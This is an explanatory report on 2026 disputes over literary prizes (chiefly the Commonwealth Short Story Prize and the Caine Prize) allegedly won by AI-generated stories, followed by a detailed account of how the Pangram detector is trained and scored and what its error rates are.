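# Literary prizes awarded to stories that appear to be AI-generated

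## How literary prizes choose winners, and what changed in 2026

On 15 October 2026 the British magazine *Prospect* released a podcast episode, *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author*, about whether it matters that literary prizes are going to stories that appear to be AI-generated. In it, Alona Ferber and Imaan Irfan of *Prospect* talk with Alys Key, a technology journalist who edits the *Londoner*. Disputes over awards prompted the conversation. The most recent began on 11 October, when the American magazine *The Atlantic* published an article suggesting that AI wrote the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing.

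That was one of several such disputes in 2026. In most of them, a jury chose a story and someone outside the prize then announced that detection software had flagged it as machine-written. Two organisers reviewed their winners and confirmed them, and a third dropped a novel from its longlist. To follow these disputes, it helps to know how a prize chooses its winner, especially who reads a story before it wins and who vouches that its author wrote it.

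### Open prizes for unpublished stories

An open story prize takes unpublished work directly from writers. The organisers set a word limit and a deadline, and a team of first readers cuts the entries down to a longlist. Judges, usually established authors, then pick a shortlist and a winner. The winner gets money and, in most cases, publication, which can matter more than the money to a writer who hasn't published a book. Many competitions charge an entry fee to help pay for the prize and the reading, but others are free.

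The Commonwealth Short Story Prize, run by the intergovernmental Commonwealth Foundation, is the largest short story prize that is free to enter. Any adult citizen of a Commonwealth country may submit a story of 2,000 to 5,000 words in any of thirteen languages. The 2026 prize received 7,806 entries (Commonwealth Foundation, *Revisit the 2026 prize*, 2026). First readers reduce the entries to a longlist of 200, which goes to a chair and five judges, one from each region of the Commonwealth. The panel chooses a shortlist of about 25, then five regional winners, and finally an overall winner from those five. A regional winner receives £2,500 and the overall winner £5,000 in total. The Free Press (2026), an American news site, remarked that the odds of winning are worse than those of getting into Harvard; about one entry in 1,560 won a regional prize in 2026.

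Because of the number of entries, much depends on the first readers. Even if every story had been the minimum length, the 2026 entries would have totalled more than 15 million words, too many for a panel of six to read. The first readers therefore reject about 97 per cent of the stories before any judge sees them. The remaining stories get far more attention. Razmi Farook, the Foundation's director-general, wrote in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that at least seven people read each winning story. Haste at the final stage is therefore unlikely to explain how a machine-written story got through the selection process, if one did.

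Smaller competitions work the same way with fewer people. The Bristol Short Story Prize's *Announcing the 2025 Winners* (2025) reports that three judges chose the top three stories from 1,800 submissions. At the *North American Review*, a US literary magazine, one author, Molly Antopol, picked the winner from 14 finalists out of 475 entries, and the magazine is printing all 14, according to its *Winners of the 2026 Short Story Prize* (2026). Some organisers reward writers at each stage. Galley Beggar Press, a small English publisher, gives longlisted writers £50 in book vouchers and shortlisted writers £200, and the winner of its 2026/27 prize will get £3,000.

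Farook (2026) points out in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that many of the prize's finalists are early in their careers because entry is free and judging is anonymous. But if a story's authorship comes into question, judges who don't know the writer's name cannot compare the story with the writer's other work. A beginner may have published little to compare it with in any case.

The Commonwealth prize relies on entrants to confirm, under its rules, that their stories are their own original work. In May 2026 the Foundation did not run entries through detection software, because it did not want to give unpublished fiction to a third party. It therefore had no estimate of how many of the 7,806 stories were AI-generated. Farook said the prize had to work on trust until a reliable alternative existed.

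### Prizes for published work

Other prizes consider only work that is already in print or about to be. An editor has accepted the text before the jury sees it, and the publisher usually enters it. The rules in the Booker Prize Foundation's *Enter the Children's Booker Prize 2027* allow only publishers to submit books, not authors, translators, illustrators or agents.

The Caine Prize, worth £10,000, belongs to this group, although it goes to a single short story. Publishers submit the stories, and the 2026 winner first appeared in the magazine *The Shallow Tales Review*.

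Juries for French novel prizes shorten their lists of candidates over the autumn. Fnac, a chain of shops selling books and electronics, starts with 30 novels from the new season. A jury of 400 of its booksellers and 400 reader members then chooses five finalists (Fnac Darty, *2026 Prix du Roman Fnac*, 2026). The Académie Goncourt, the literary society behind the best-known French book prize, put sixteen authors on its first list of 2026 (Le Nouvelliste, *Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien nominated for the 2026 Goncourt Prize*, 2026) and shortens the list in later rounds.

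Two of the disputed awards of 2026 went to published work, which might seem safer from disputes over authorship. Jurors know the author's name, and an editor has often worked with the author on the text and may have seen earlier versions. The text is also public, so jurors can mostly use a detector without worrying about exposing unpublished work. But an editor who accepts a finished story from a stranger may know no more about how it was written than a competition reader does. A prize also brings a story more readers, some of whom now check for signs of AI. "The Blue Fighter", the Caine winner, was already in print, but the article in *The Atlantic* came out only after it won.

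### AI-assisted and AI-generated

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A detector is software that estimates, sometimes wrongly, whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Pangram, the commercial detector cited in most of the 2026 accusations, compares patterns in the text with patterns known from machine writing, according to The New World, a British weekly.

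"Written by AI" can mean very different things, and much of the quarrelling over prizes comes from people who have different things in mind. A text is AI-assisted if a person mainly wrote it and used a language model for part of the work, such as ideas, names, translation or editing. It is AI-generated if a language model produced most of the sentences, whatever the person changed afterwards. These are the two ends of a range. Suppose an invented writer, Marta, wants to enter a competition with a story about a ferry mechanic who stops going home. She could use a chatbot in at least four ways:

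1. Marta writes every sentence herself but cannot think of a name for the ferry. She asks the chatbot for twenty names and takes one.
2. Marta writes a complete draft, then asks the chatbot to correct the grammar and tighten the slow passages. She accepts most of its changes, and perhaps one sentence in ten now contains wording that she did not choose.
3. Marta types in her plot and the chatbot produces the draft. She spends two weeks on it, cuts a third, rewords a good many sentences and writes a new ending.
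4. Marta asks for a 3,000-word literary story about a ferry mechanic and submits the result as it stands.

A story is AI-assisted if the writer takes a name or accepts edits from a chatbot. If the chatbot wrote the draft, the story is AI-generated, even though Marta may have spent more hours repairing it than another writer would spend writing her own. Some people will find that unfair to Marta. The definition is based on where the sentences came from because most of the accusations are about that, and it doesn't settle how much credit she deserves for her two weeks of work.

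Cases in the middle of the range are hard to classify. If the chatbot had edited nearly every line of Marta's draft, it would be unclear whose sentences they were. Translation is also difficult to classify. A writer might compose a story in Shona and have a language model translate it into English, so that the model chose every English word. The story still counts as AI-assisted because a person composed it, but a detector might well treat it like any other machine text.

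Real prizewinning works also vary in how much AI contributed to them. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Yu's list of awards to works with known or suspected AI use, includes a Japanese story whose author apparently took only the name of a fictional disease from AI, and a Chinese story that AI produced over 66 rounds of prompting.

Older entry rules do not always settle whether Marta can enter her story. A promise that a story is one's "own original work" plainly rules out submitting the chatbot's story unchanged. It is less clear whether the promise rules out a draft the chatbot tightened, and an honest entrant could sign it after accepting a hundred small edits.

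Detectors are also limited because they examine only the finished text, and whether a story was AI-assisted or AI-generated depends on how it was written. For this reason, the Commonwealth Foundation and the Caine Prize both used drafts and interviews when they reviewed their winners.

### The disputed awards of 2026

AI was already involved in literary prizes before 2026. Yu's list goes back to 2020, and many of the works on it won with the organisers' full knowledge. There had also been accusations, including one that led a Singapore poetry competition to recall its list of winners in 2024. The change in 2026 was a run of disputes at well-known prizes, most of them started by people who had no part in the judging. Once a winning story is online, anyone can paste it into a detector and post the score. Compact, an American magazine, reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton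 business school, did this in May with a regional winner of the Commonwealth prize. A writer, Nabeel Qureshi, made a similar claim about the winner of a *Harper's Bazaar* competition, according to UnHerd (2026), a British opinion site whose article was openly hostile to the winners. The accuser in the Caine case was a journalist, Vauhini Vara.

The fullest overview of the Caine and Goncourt outcomes is *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (5 December 2026), from the American public broadcaster NPR. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) gives the date of the final Commonwealth award. The Caine trustees published their decision in the Caine Prize's *Press*.

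| Date in 2026 | Prize and work | Accusation | Outcome as of early December | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June | Commonwealth Short Story Prize: "The Serpent in the Grove" | Mollick posted that Pangram rated it 100 per cent AI-generated | Review satisfied the Foundation that the winners had not used AI to write their stories; overall winner on 30 June | Compact, Farook, Scroll.in |
| By July | *Harper's Bazaar* UK short story competition: "Back and Forth" | Qureshi said it was 100 per cent AI-generated | No known finding by the magazine | UnHerd |
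| September to October | Prix du Roman Fnac (won) and Prix Goncourt (longlisted): *C'était ça ou mourir* | Allegations that the author used AI | Goncourt organisers investigated and dropped it from the longlist; its Quebec publisher cut ties with the author | NPR, Yu |
| October to November | Caine Prize: "The Blue Fighter" | Vara reported that Pangram flagged almost the whole story | Review found no evidence of generative AI; award confirmed on 11 November | NPR, Caine Prize |

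All three authors whose cases led to an investigation have denied the charge. Jamir Nazir, who wrote "The Serpent in the Grove", was among the shortlisted writers who, according to Farook, each told the Foundation that they had used no AI. Thélyson Orélien denied that a machine had generated any sentence of *C'était ça ou mourir*. Simbarashe Kundizeza said on X that he wrote "The Blue Fighter", as the BBC reported in *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026).

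The table records organisers' decisions, which don't prove whether AI wrote a story. The two reviews that confirmed a winner used evidence that the public has not seen in full, and a detector's score is an estimate. The organisers also faced different decisions. The Goncourt organisers were deciding whether to keep a book under consideration, while the Commonwealth Foundation and the Caine trustees were deciding whether to withdraw an honour they had already announced.

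Even the organisers who stood by their winners changed how they work. The Commonwealth Foundation postponed its 2027 competition until January to review its entry rules and judging, according to its *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). The British magazine *Granta*, which had published the regional winners every year since 2012, stopped after the accusation against Nazir, according to Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026). For 2027, the Caine Prize is asking publishers to declare whether and how AI was used in each story they submit, and it is asking shortlisted writers for a declaration too. In France, the backers of another prize want to honour AI-generated novels openly, a plan that Dancey-Downs attacked in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, published in *Prospect*.

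## The Commonwealth Short Story Prize: accused, reviewed and confirmed

The 2026 Commonwealth prize ran into trouble within a week of naming its regional winners. *Granta* published the five winning stories on its website on 12 May, according to Kejera, a day before the Commonwealth Foundation's scheduled announcement. None of the five writers had been shortlisted for the prize before. Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago won for the Caribbean with "The Serpent in the Grove", a 3,385-word story.

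The main character, Vishnu, is a poor farmer in rural Trinidad with a young wife, Sita, and a child. He becomes obsessed with Zoongie, who works in the village rum shop, and decides to kill Sita by tricking her into falling down a well in a hidden grove, but the plan fails. On the Commonwealth Foundation's page for the prize, Sharma Taylor, the Jamaican novelist who judged the Caribbean entries, praised the story's "precise yet richly evocative" language and the "remarkable economy" of its imagery.

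### From a hunch to a score

Readers suspected that Nazir's story was AI-generated before anyone is known to have run it through a detector. In *Everyone is an AI Cop Now*, Ilo (2026) describes coming across a post in the early hours of 17 May in which the Nigerian critic Chimezie Chike accused Nazir. The next day Nabeel Qureshi wrote on X that a ChatGPT-generated story had won a prestigious literary prize. Qureshi pointed to the story's "Not X, not Y, but Z" sentences and to its humming grove, because humming things are common in chatbot fiction. According to Pangram's *AI is writing prize winning fiction* (2026), another X user then pasted the story into Pangram's detector, which rated it 100 per cent AI-generated.

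Ethan Mollick posted the same score on Bluesky and called the award "a Turing Test of sorts". In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. James O'Sullivan, who writes about computational methods in the humanities, took the comparison as a concession that people cannot reliably recognise machine prose by reading it. If they could, O'Sullivan argued in remarks quoted in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), nobody would need a test.

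The reader's hunch and Pangram's score support each other less than they appear to, because both respond to the surface of the prose. A human writer whose style resembled a chatbot's could mislead both. Detectors also disagreed about this story. The figure that spread on social media was Pangram's estimate alone, and Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* (2026), a copy of a report in *The Independent*, reports that two other detectors, one made by the writing-software company QuillBot, rated the story as human. These results don't cancel out Pangram's, since some detectors are much better than others.

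### The same prose, mocked and praised

Much of the argument was about individual sentences. UnHerd picked out the description of a stifling room with "No fan, no bulb, no hum", followed by a dash and the thin light that the room did have. O'Sullivan called this use of negation before a reveal one of the most reliable habits of current language models when they are asked to sound literary. The quoted words are also a list of three, a pattern that Lit Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI* found elsewhere in the story, as when the narrator counts off the effects of one drink, then two, then three.

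The similes drew the most mockery. Marlon James, a Jamaican novelist who has won the Booker Prize, asked people to forget AI for a second and consider that an international competition had gone to a story with the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". His complaint was about the judges' taste, and it would apply even if Nazir had written every word. Kevin Jared Hosein, a Trinidadian writer who won the Caribbean prize in 2015, found that none of the metaphors and similes served the characters or the plot, and that the story never stayed on a moment long enough to sustain any tension. AI stories usually strike him the same way.

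Critics also mentioned the dashes in "The Serpent in the Grove". The Global Voices article counted about 28, or roughly one every 120 words, and asked how many would be too many, a question nobody has answered well. Language models learned their dashes, negations and lists from human writing, so these features point to a machine only to the extent that machines use them more than human writers of similar fiction do. None of these critics made that comparison for the story.

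O'Sullivan suggested a more systematic approach, stylometry, which measures a writer's habits by counting very common words such as "the", "and" and "of". Comparing those counts with the counts in a larger collection of texts gives a fairly reliable guide to who wrote what. The method works only if there is enough other writing that is certainly by the same person, and for a new author there often isn't.

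Some observers thought the story had won because of its style, and that the style was little evidence of who had written it. The American novelist Tony Tulathimutte said the news should not disturb anyone who knows what awards judges tend to favour. O'Sullivan saw warning signs in the prose but conceded that Nazir might well have written it, and said it wouldn't be the first formulaic story to win an award. Other critics argued more broadly that the prize rewards a postcolonial formula that a language model can easily reproduce.

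According to a *Wired* article cited by Global Voices, people also accused jury member Taylor of using AI to write her praise of the story, and Pangram rated that text as AI-assisted. The passage is about 75 words long, which gives a detector very little text to analyze, and the entry rules for stories do not apply to it.

### The other winners and the archive

Pangram's staff then ran the software on every regional winner in the Foundation's online archive, which goes back to the first prize in 2012. At five winners a year, that is about 75 stories. Jenna Russell, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland and then an intern at Pangram, reported the results. Pangram flagged three of the five winners from 2026 and one from 2025. It flagged none of the earlier ones, Scroll.in reported.

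| Award | Writer | Story | Pangram's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, Africa | Lisa-Anne Julien, South Africa | "Me and Ma'am" | Not flagged |
| 2026, Asia | Sharon Aruparayil, India | "Mehendi Nights" | 88 or 92 per cent AI (reports differ) |
| 2026, Canada and Europe | John Edward DeMicoli, Malta | "The Bastion's Shadow" | 100 per cent AI |
| 2026, Caribbean | Jamir Nazir, Trinidad and Tobago | "The Serpent in the Grove" | 100 per cent AI |
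| 2026, Pacific | Holly Ann Miller, New Zealand | "Second Skin" | Not flagged |
| 2025, overall winner | Chanel Sutherland, Canada | "Descend" | 88 per cent AI |

Scroll.in reported a score of 88 per cent for "Mehendi Nights", while UnHerd's article *Did AI Game the Commonwealth Prize?* reported 92. Scroll.in may have confused the story with "Descend", for which Pangram published a score of 88 per cent. The percentages are the share of a text that the software attributes to AI, not the probability that the writer used AI. Pangram said its score for "Descend" meant that the story was mostly AI-generated, with some human-written content.

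The archive of past winners is probably the best evidence the accusers have. Critics of detectors often object that they mistake ornate prose, or English from outside Britain and the United States, for machine writing. If Pangram made that mistake often, it should have flagged some of the older winners, which came from the same regions and won the same prize. Pangram flagged none of the about 55 winners from 2012 to 2022, which ChatGPT cannot have written because it only became public in November 2022. In *The Atlantic* in May, the journalist Vauhini Vara, who later wrote about the Caine Prize winner, called the archive a useful data set for an informal test, according to Longreads (2026).

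The test has limits, though. It covered only 55 stories, and a detector that wrongly flagged one human story in twenty would still get through all of them without a mistake about 6 per cent of the time. The older stories had also been online for years, so Pangram may have trained its software on some of them as examples of human writing, which would make them easier to classify correctly. Pangram also sells detection, so it benefits commercially from a scandal that its product uncovered.

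Kejera objected that nobody had asked the authors' express permission before feeding their stories to the software. The exercise also put new authors under suspicion, including Sutherland, who was born in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, lives in Montreal, and had won the overall prize in 2025 against 7,920 entrants. In "Descend", enslaved Africans tell their life stories as the ship carrying them sinks, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2025 prize* (2025). The Foundation has announced no finding against Sutherland. Its later review covered the 2026 winners, so the case against "Descend" consists of a detector's score.

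### What the accused writers said

Good Morning America reported in late May that it could not contact Nazir and that the publisher would not share his details. He then defended himself on LinkedIn, where he wrote that detectors were "completely unreliable" and produced false positives on highly polished human prose. He argued that algorithms should not get to decide that a human being is incapable of writing at a high level.

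Nazir told Erica Wagner of the British newspaper *The Observer* that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates with speech-to-text software and edits very little by keyboard. In a film the Foundation released with the final result, he said that "The Serpent in the Grove" had gone through six or seven drafts. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), he often wrote on his phone and refined each line before starting the next, because he could see only a few lines at a time.

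This account fits some of what the critics disliked. A writer who polishes one line at a time on a small screen might well produce striking sentences that don't add up to a scene, which is close to Hosein's complaint. But people also expect these qualities from a language model, so the account cannot settle the question without the drafts.

DeMicoli gave the most detailed reply. He told the Maltese site WhosWho.mt (2026) that the Foundation had examined his handwritten notes, drafts, revisions and planning material. The record also included writings he had published since 2010, and he said several passages in "The Bastion's Shadow" came from them, some word for word. The site published photographs of earlier stages of the story.

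He also argued that the accusers had tested the wrong text. The judges read the manuscript he submitted, whereas people online tested the version on *Granta*'s website. DeMicoli said the story had been edited in between, with grammatical corrections, restructuring, rewritten passages and added explanations, and that the software had marked some of this new material as AI-generated. He took that as proof that the scores were worthless as evidence about the author.

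It is not clear who did this editing. According to Defector's *The written word is having a rough week*, *Granta* said it had only copy-edited the winning stories, which does not usually include rewriting passages. However, Ilo writes that the prize's administrators assign each winning writer an editor before publication, so that editor may have made the larger changes. Pangram was wrong about the flagged passages if an editor rewrote them by hand. If the editor used a chatbot, Pangram could have been right about the passages while the accusers were wrong about DeMicoli.

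However, editing alone can hardly explain the result. Pangram attributed the whole published story to AI, so if DeMicoli's account is correct, it must also have misjudged whatever survived from the manuscript. His older writings offer a way to check. ChatGPT cannot have written any passage that he published before its release in November 2022 and reused word for word, so a score of 100 per cent would be wrong about that passage. Comparing such passages with the story would therefore be more useful than a general complaint about detectors.

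Sharon Aruparayil said less in public about the charge. Farook reported denials from shortlisted writers including her and Nazir, and *Granta* later wrote that the accused authors had strongly rejected the accusations. In a comment for the announcement of her win, Aruparayil, then twenty-five, said she had first entered the prize at eighteen and could not have written "Mehendi Nights" at that age, or even at twenty. In the story, set in a world based on the tenements of Mumbai, women are forbidden language and a girl's henna painting helps them to speak. Aruparayil is turning the story into her first book.

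### Granta and the chatbot

*Granta* had published the stories, but its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, stressed in a statement that the magazine's editors had no control over the selection and no part in picking the jury. The statement, which *The Guardian* was quoting by 19 May, also said that *Granta* had shown "The Serpent in the Grove" to Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, and asked whether it was AI-generated.

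Claude concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but ended its answer more cautiously. It picked out two passages that did not fit the pattern, Zoongie's morning greeting and a paragraph about farming an acre of land. Both contained oddly specific details of a kind that, according to Claude, models still struggle to come up with unprompted. If the story had a human core, Claude wrote, it was in those passages, and the writer had used AI to elaborate around them.

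This is weak evidence. Claude is a general-purpose chatbot, and *Granta* gave no figures for how often it answers this kind of question correctly. Its answer reads like close criticism, with specific passages and a theory of how the story came about, which makes it more persuasive than a bare score but no more reliable. It also made the accusation less clear, because a story that a person wrote and a chatbot then expanded would be different from the fully AI-generated story that Mollick had described.

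Rausing wrote that the judges might have given a prize to "an instance of AI plagiarism" and that perhaps nobody would ever know. She found it ironic that, apart from human hunches, AI was the most efficient tool for revealing AI text, and she acknowledged that the chatbot's criticism might reflect its own bias. *Granta* therefore kept the stories online while the Foundation looked into the case. The magazine added a note to all the winning stories, not just the three that Pangram had flagged. According to Gizmodo's *The scandal over a supposedly AI-written award-winning short story*, *Granta* promised in the note to keep the stories online "until definite evidence comes to light".

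The magazine later ended the arrangement. Scroll.in quotes its announcement that the Granta Trust board had decided to stop all external publishing partnerships for the sake of the magazine's "editorial integrity". The board referred to "speculation" about the stories but made no finding about any author. The decision concerned control, since *Granta* had put its name to stories that other people selected and then had to answer for them.

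*Granta* had evidently decided to withdraw before the Foundation published the result of its review on 22 June, because the published document included a reply to the magazine's change of policy. The withdrawal was therefore not a response to the published verdict. Brittle Paper (2026), a website about African literature, read it as a sign that a verdict from the organisers does not restore confidence across the publishing world. That may be true, but *Granta*'s withdrawal is poor evidence for it.

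### What the Foundation examined

On 19 May, one day after the posts by Qureshi and Mollick, Farook issued a statement defending the judges and the writers. Farook objected to uploading unpublished work because of concerns about consent and artistic ownership, and argued that detectors make mistakes, whereas a writer can explain where a story came from and how it developed. For the time being, the prize would operate on "the principle of trust".

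The consent argument is reasonable for the entries as a whole, because people who enter a competition agree to let its readers and judges see their work but have not agreed to share it with a software company. But it does little to explain why the Foundation could not test the five winning stories, which anyone could read on *Granta*'s website and which strangers had already tested. The argument would apply to the winners' submitted manuscripts, which in DeMicoli's case differed from the published text, but the Foundation could have asked the five writers for permission to test those.

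Farook also wrote on 19 May that the Foundation had "confirmed", after further consultation, that the shortlisted writers had used no AI. In a second statement on 22 May, Farook promised a review, which took a month. Farook objected in the same statement to the tone of the discussion and spoke of a duty of care towards writers who were facing worldwide attention for the first time.

The review was more thorough than the first response. Foundation staff spoke in detail with all five regional winners, including the two whom Pangram had not flagged, about how they had written their stories. They also looked at working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. On 22 June Farook announced that the Foundation was satisfied "that AI was not used to write the winning stories" and that all five awards would stand.

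The Foundation still had not run the stories through a detector, again citing consent. In May it had mainly emphasised that detectors were fallible, but in June Farook accepted that they could be useful, though not conclusive, indicators. He said the Foundation had begun to discuss with other organisations how prizes might use them.

Drafts are useful evidence because a person who submits a chatbot's story unchanged has no earlier versions and would have to invent some. However, the Foundation published only its conclusion. It released no drafts, named no outside examiner, and did not say which kinds of evidence each writer had supplied. Readers therefore cannot tell whether all five cases were equally clear, or whether one writer had dated files and another had mostly a convincing account.

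The Foundation also had an interest in the outcome, since finding against a winner would have embarrassed it, and the judges it consulted had chosen the stories. Jarrel de Matas, an assistant professor at the University of Texas Medical Branch, had already complained to Global Voices in the spring that the prize was not very transparent about how it judges stories. However, the people who ran the review saw evidence that none of the accusers had seen, and writers may have good reasons to keep their notes private.

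The review clearly rejected the charge that the winning stories were AI-generated, but it is less certain whether it also ruled out lighter help, such as a chatbot correcting the grammar. In May Farook said that the writers had used no AI, but the June statement was about whether they had used AI "to write" the stories. Reports of the entry rules also differ. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* says that entrants had to confirm they had created their work without AI assistance, while Farook's summary of the rules mentions only a promise of original work.

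### The overall prize

The judges then gave Nazir the overall prize. The Foundation revealed the result in a film about the five regional winners, which Scroll.in dates to 30 June and the Bangladeshi newspaper *The Daily Star* to 1 July. Louise Doughty, the British novelist who chaired the panel, called "The Serpent in the Grove" "original, poetic and deeply moving". Nazir said in the film that the story came from his childhood, when he walked to school past rum shops where cane workers gathered, and saw what alcohol did to their families.

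Farook now gave detectors' inconsistent results as a further reason for leaving them out of the review. *The Daily Star*, as reposted by Repeating Islands, paraphrased Farook as saying that a literary work should be judged by the text and its development, not by an automated assessment.

The award kept the dispute going. *The Guardian* called the winner a story "accused of being AI-written" in its headline on 1 July, and two days later *The Atlantic* ran an article in which Nazir told his side. He asked in an interview with the *Times of India* whether people were now saying that only AI could write such polished prose. O'Sullivan had worried in the spring about writers in Nazir's position. He did not want authors to win prizes with machine-written work, but he also did not want a detector screenshot and a Bluesky post to be enough to brand someone a fraud.

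The Commonwealth Foundation has stood by the outcome of its review. When it postponed the 2027 competition, it said that staff, entrants, readers and judges needed to be better prepared for AI, and it assured future entrants that real people read the stories at every stage.

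## Pangram: how the detector works and what its score means

The Commonwealth Foundation decided its case without using an AI detector, but its critics relied mostly on one, Pangram. Whether the critics were right to rely on it depends on how the software works and how often it is wrong.

Pangram Labs, a small company in Brooklyn, sells the detector and replaces its model every few months, so test results for one version may not hold for the next. Pangram 3.3 came out on 13 May 2026, the day after *Granta* published the Commonwealth winners. Pangram 4 followed on 29 July, about ten weeks before *The Atlantic* wrote about the Caine Prize.

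### Older detectors and predictable words

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "she poured herself a cup of", for example, it gives "tea" a high probability and "gravel" a low one. Many early detectors ran a text through a language model and measured how surprising its words were on average, a quantity called perplexity. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. The original version of GPTZero, a competitor of Pangram, also measured how much the surprise varied within a text.

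But people write predictable prose too. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, the founders of Pangram Labs, point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) that these detectors fail on documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which language models were trained on and can predict almost word for word. A detector's error rate also depends on the score at which it flags a text. *Who Writes What* (2025) gives figures for several open-source detectors at a middling threshold. LLMDet flagged 96 per cent of human texts, while Binoculars flagged almost none. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew its detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy. Detectors got much of their bad reputation around that time, in some cases deservedly.

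### Training on pairs and on mistakes

Pangram does not measure predictability. It is a neural network that learns from labelled examples, and Emi and Spero's report describes the training in roughly five steps:

1. The company collects human writing. Its pool held about 28 million documents, all from 2021 or earlier, so that hardly any could be machine-written. Seven million came from books and 300,000 were creative writing.
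2. A language model writes a counterpart to each human text in the training set, on the same topic and at about the same length. For a student's essay, the model might first suggest a title for the original and then write a new essay under that title. Sometimes it also receives the opening sentences, which push it towards the same style.
3. The company removes giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay". Otherwise the network would learn to look only for those.
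4. The network trains on the human texts and their counterparts until it can tell them apart.
5. The company runs the network over the rest of the human pool and picks out texts that it wrongly calls AI. A language model writes counterparts to these as well, the new pairs go into the training set, and the network trains again. The cycle repeats for as long as the results improve.

The pairs keep the network from relying on subject matter. If the human texts were mostly ghost stories and the machine texts mostly business letters, it could classify them well by subject alone. The fifth step is needed because most texts are so easy to classify that adding more of them doesn't improve the network. With randomly chosen examples, accuracy did not rise above about 98 per cent, however many the company added. Retraining on mistakes cut the share of human creative writing wrongly flagged from 1.51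 per cent to 0.02 per cent, measured on texts kept out of training.

A network trained this way contains no list of rules, such as a limit on dashes, that could explain why it flagged a story. Pangram highlights passages but gives no reasons for flagging them, which makes it hard for an accused writer to respond. A plagiarism checker points to the source that the writer may have copied, so the writer can dispute the comparison.

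*Granta*'s approach, asking a general-purpose chatbot, has become more defensible. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the strongest chatbots, given a suitable prompt, now rarely mistake human texts for AI-generated ones. Models that were more capable in general also did better at this task. In the same test, Pangram 4.1 flagged no human texts and caught 96.7 per cent of the fully AI-generated ones. But these results are for particular models and a fixed prompt, so they are of little use in judging the single question that *Granta* put to a chatbot in May.

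### What "100 per cent" means

*Pangram 4* (Utomo, 2026), a software company's guide based on Pangram's documentation, describes how the current version scores a text. The software splits a document into overlapping windows of 512 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so a window covers a little under 400 words. Within each window, the network labels every token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. The software then averages the results where windows overlap and smooths the labels into runs of about two sentences or more.

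Finally, it adds up the characters under each label. Pangram's *Inference API*, a guide for programmers, shows a sample result for a text that is 70 per cent AI-generated, 20 per cent AI-assisted and 10 per cent human. Pangram 4 classifies the whole document as AI if at least 80 per cent of it is labelled AI-generated, as human if at least 90 per cent is labelled human, and as mixed otherwise.

The percentage that accusers post is therefore the share of the text that the software labelled AI-generated. If a 3,000-word story scores 90 per cent, the labelled passages make up about 2,700 words. Any of those labels may be wrong, and a score of 100 per cent is not necessarily more reliable than one of 60. The passages of a story usually share a style, so a style that misleads the network in one passage may well mislead it in all of them.

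Pangram itself used to invite the confusion, because older versions of its software returned a number called "ai_likelihood", which the company later replaced with "fraction_ai". Pangram 4 also rates its confidence in each passage as high, medium or low. As Utomo notes, the company warns in its documentation that this rating "is not a calibrated probability estimate", so "high confidence" does not mean, say, that the label is right 95 times out of 100.

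Because the network reads each passage together with its surroundings, the same words can receive different labels. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the American essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) describes finding this out when a reader accused him of using AI. A section of about 300 words scored 100 per cent AI on its own, but the whole 5,000-word essay, including that section, scored 100 per cent human. DeBoer says he never publishes anything a language model has written or edited. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes similar changes of label in a few informal trials. These cases don't show how often labels change, but they are a good reason to test whole stories and to distrust a score for an excerpt.

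### The company's error rates

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI-generated, and its false negative rate is the share of AI-generated texts that it passes as human. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) says the company deliberately accepts more false negatives to reduce false positives.

*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the version that was current when the Commonwealth dispute began. It reports a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent on 10,495 long pieces of creative writing in English, or about one piece. On poetry the rate was 0.49 per cent, or roughly 63 of 12,769 poems, so a poetry prize has more reason to be careful with a Pangram score than a short story prize. The software missed 0.23 per cent of AI-generated creative writing.

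*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041 per cent for the next version, or about one text in 24,000, and a false negative rate of 0.34 per cent. The false positive rate comes from a million English texts from the web, of which the software wrongly flagged 41.

Only a very large test can measure such a low rate, and few outsiders could afford one. But the company chose the texts and sells the detector. Web pages are also very different from prize fiction. In the company's 2024 benchmark, the creative writing came mostly from a Reddit forum where users write stories to order, and the books came from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books.

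### What independent testers found

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested Pangram alongside two other commercial detectors and an open-source one. They collected 1,992 human passages of six kinds, including extracts from novels, and had four language models write counterparts. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never flagged human text or missed AI text. It was also the only detector that could keep false positives below 0.5 per cent without missing more AI text. The open-source detector flagged up to 78 per cent of human texts in some conditions, according to a 2025 summary of the same title from the university's Becker Friedman Institute (BFI).

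A 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI is closer to the literary cases because a third of its passages were fiction. The test used 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged 16 of the 165 fiction passages, or about 10 per cent.

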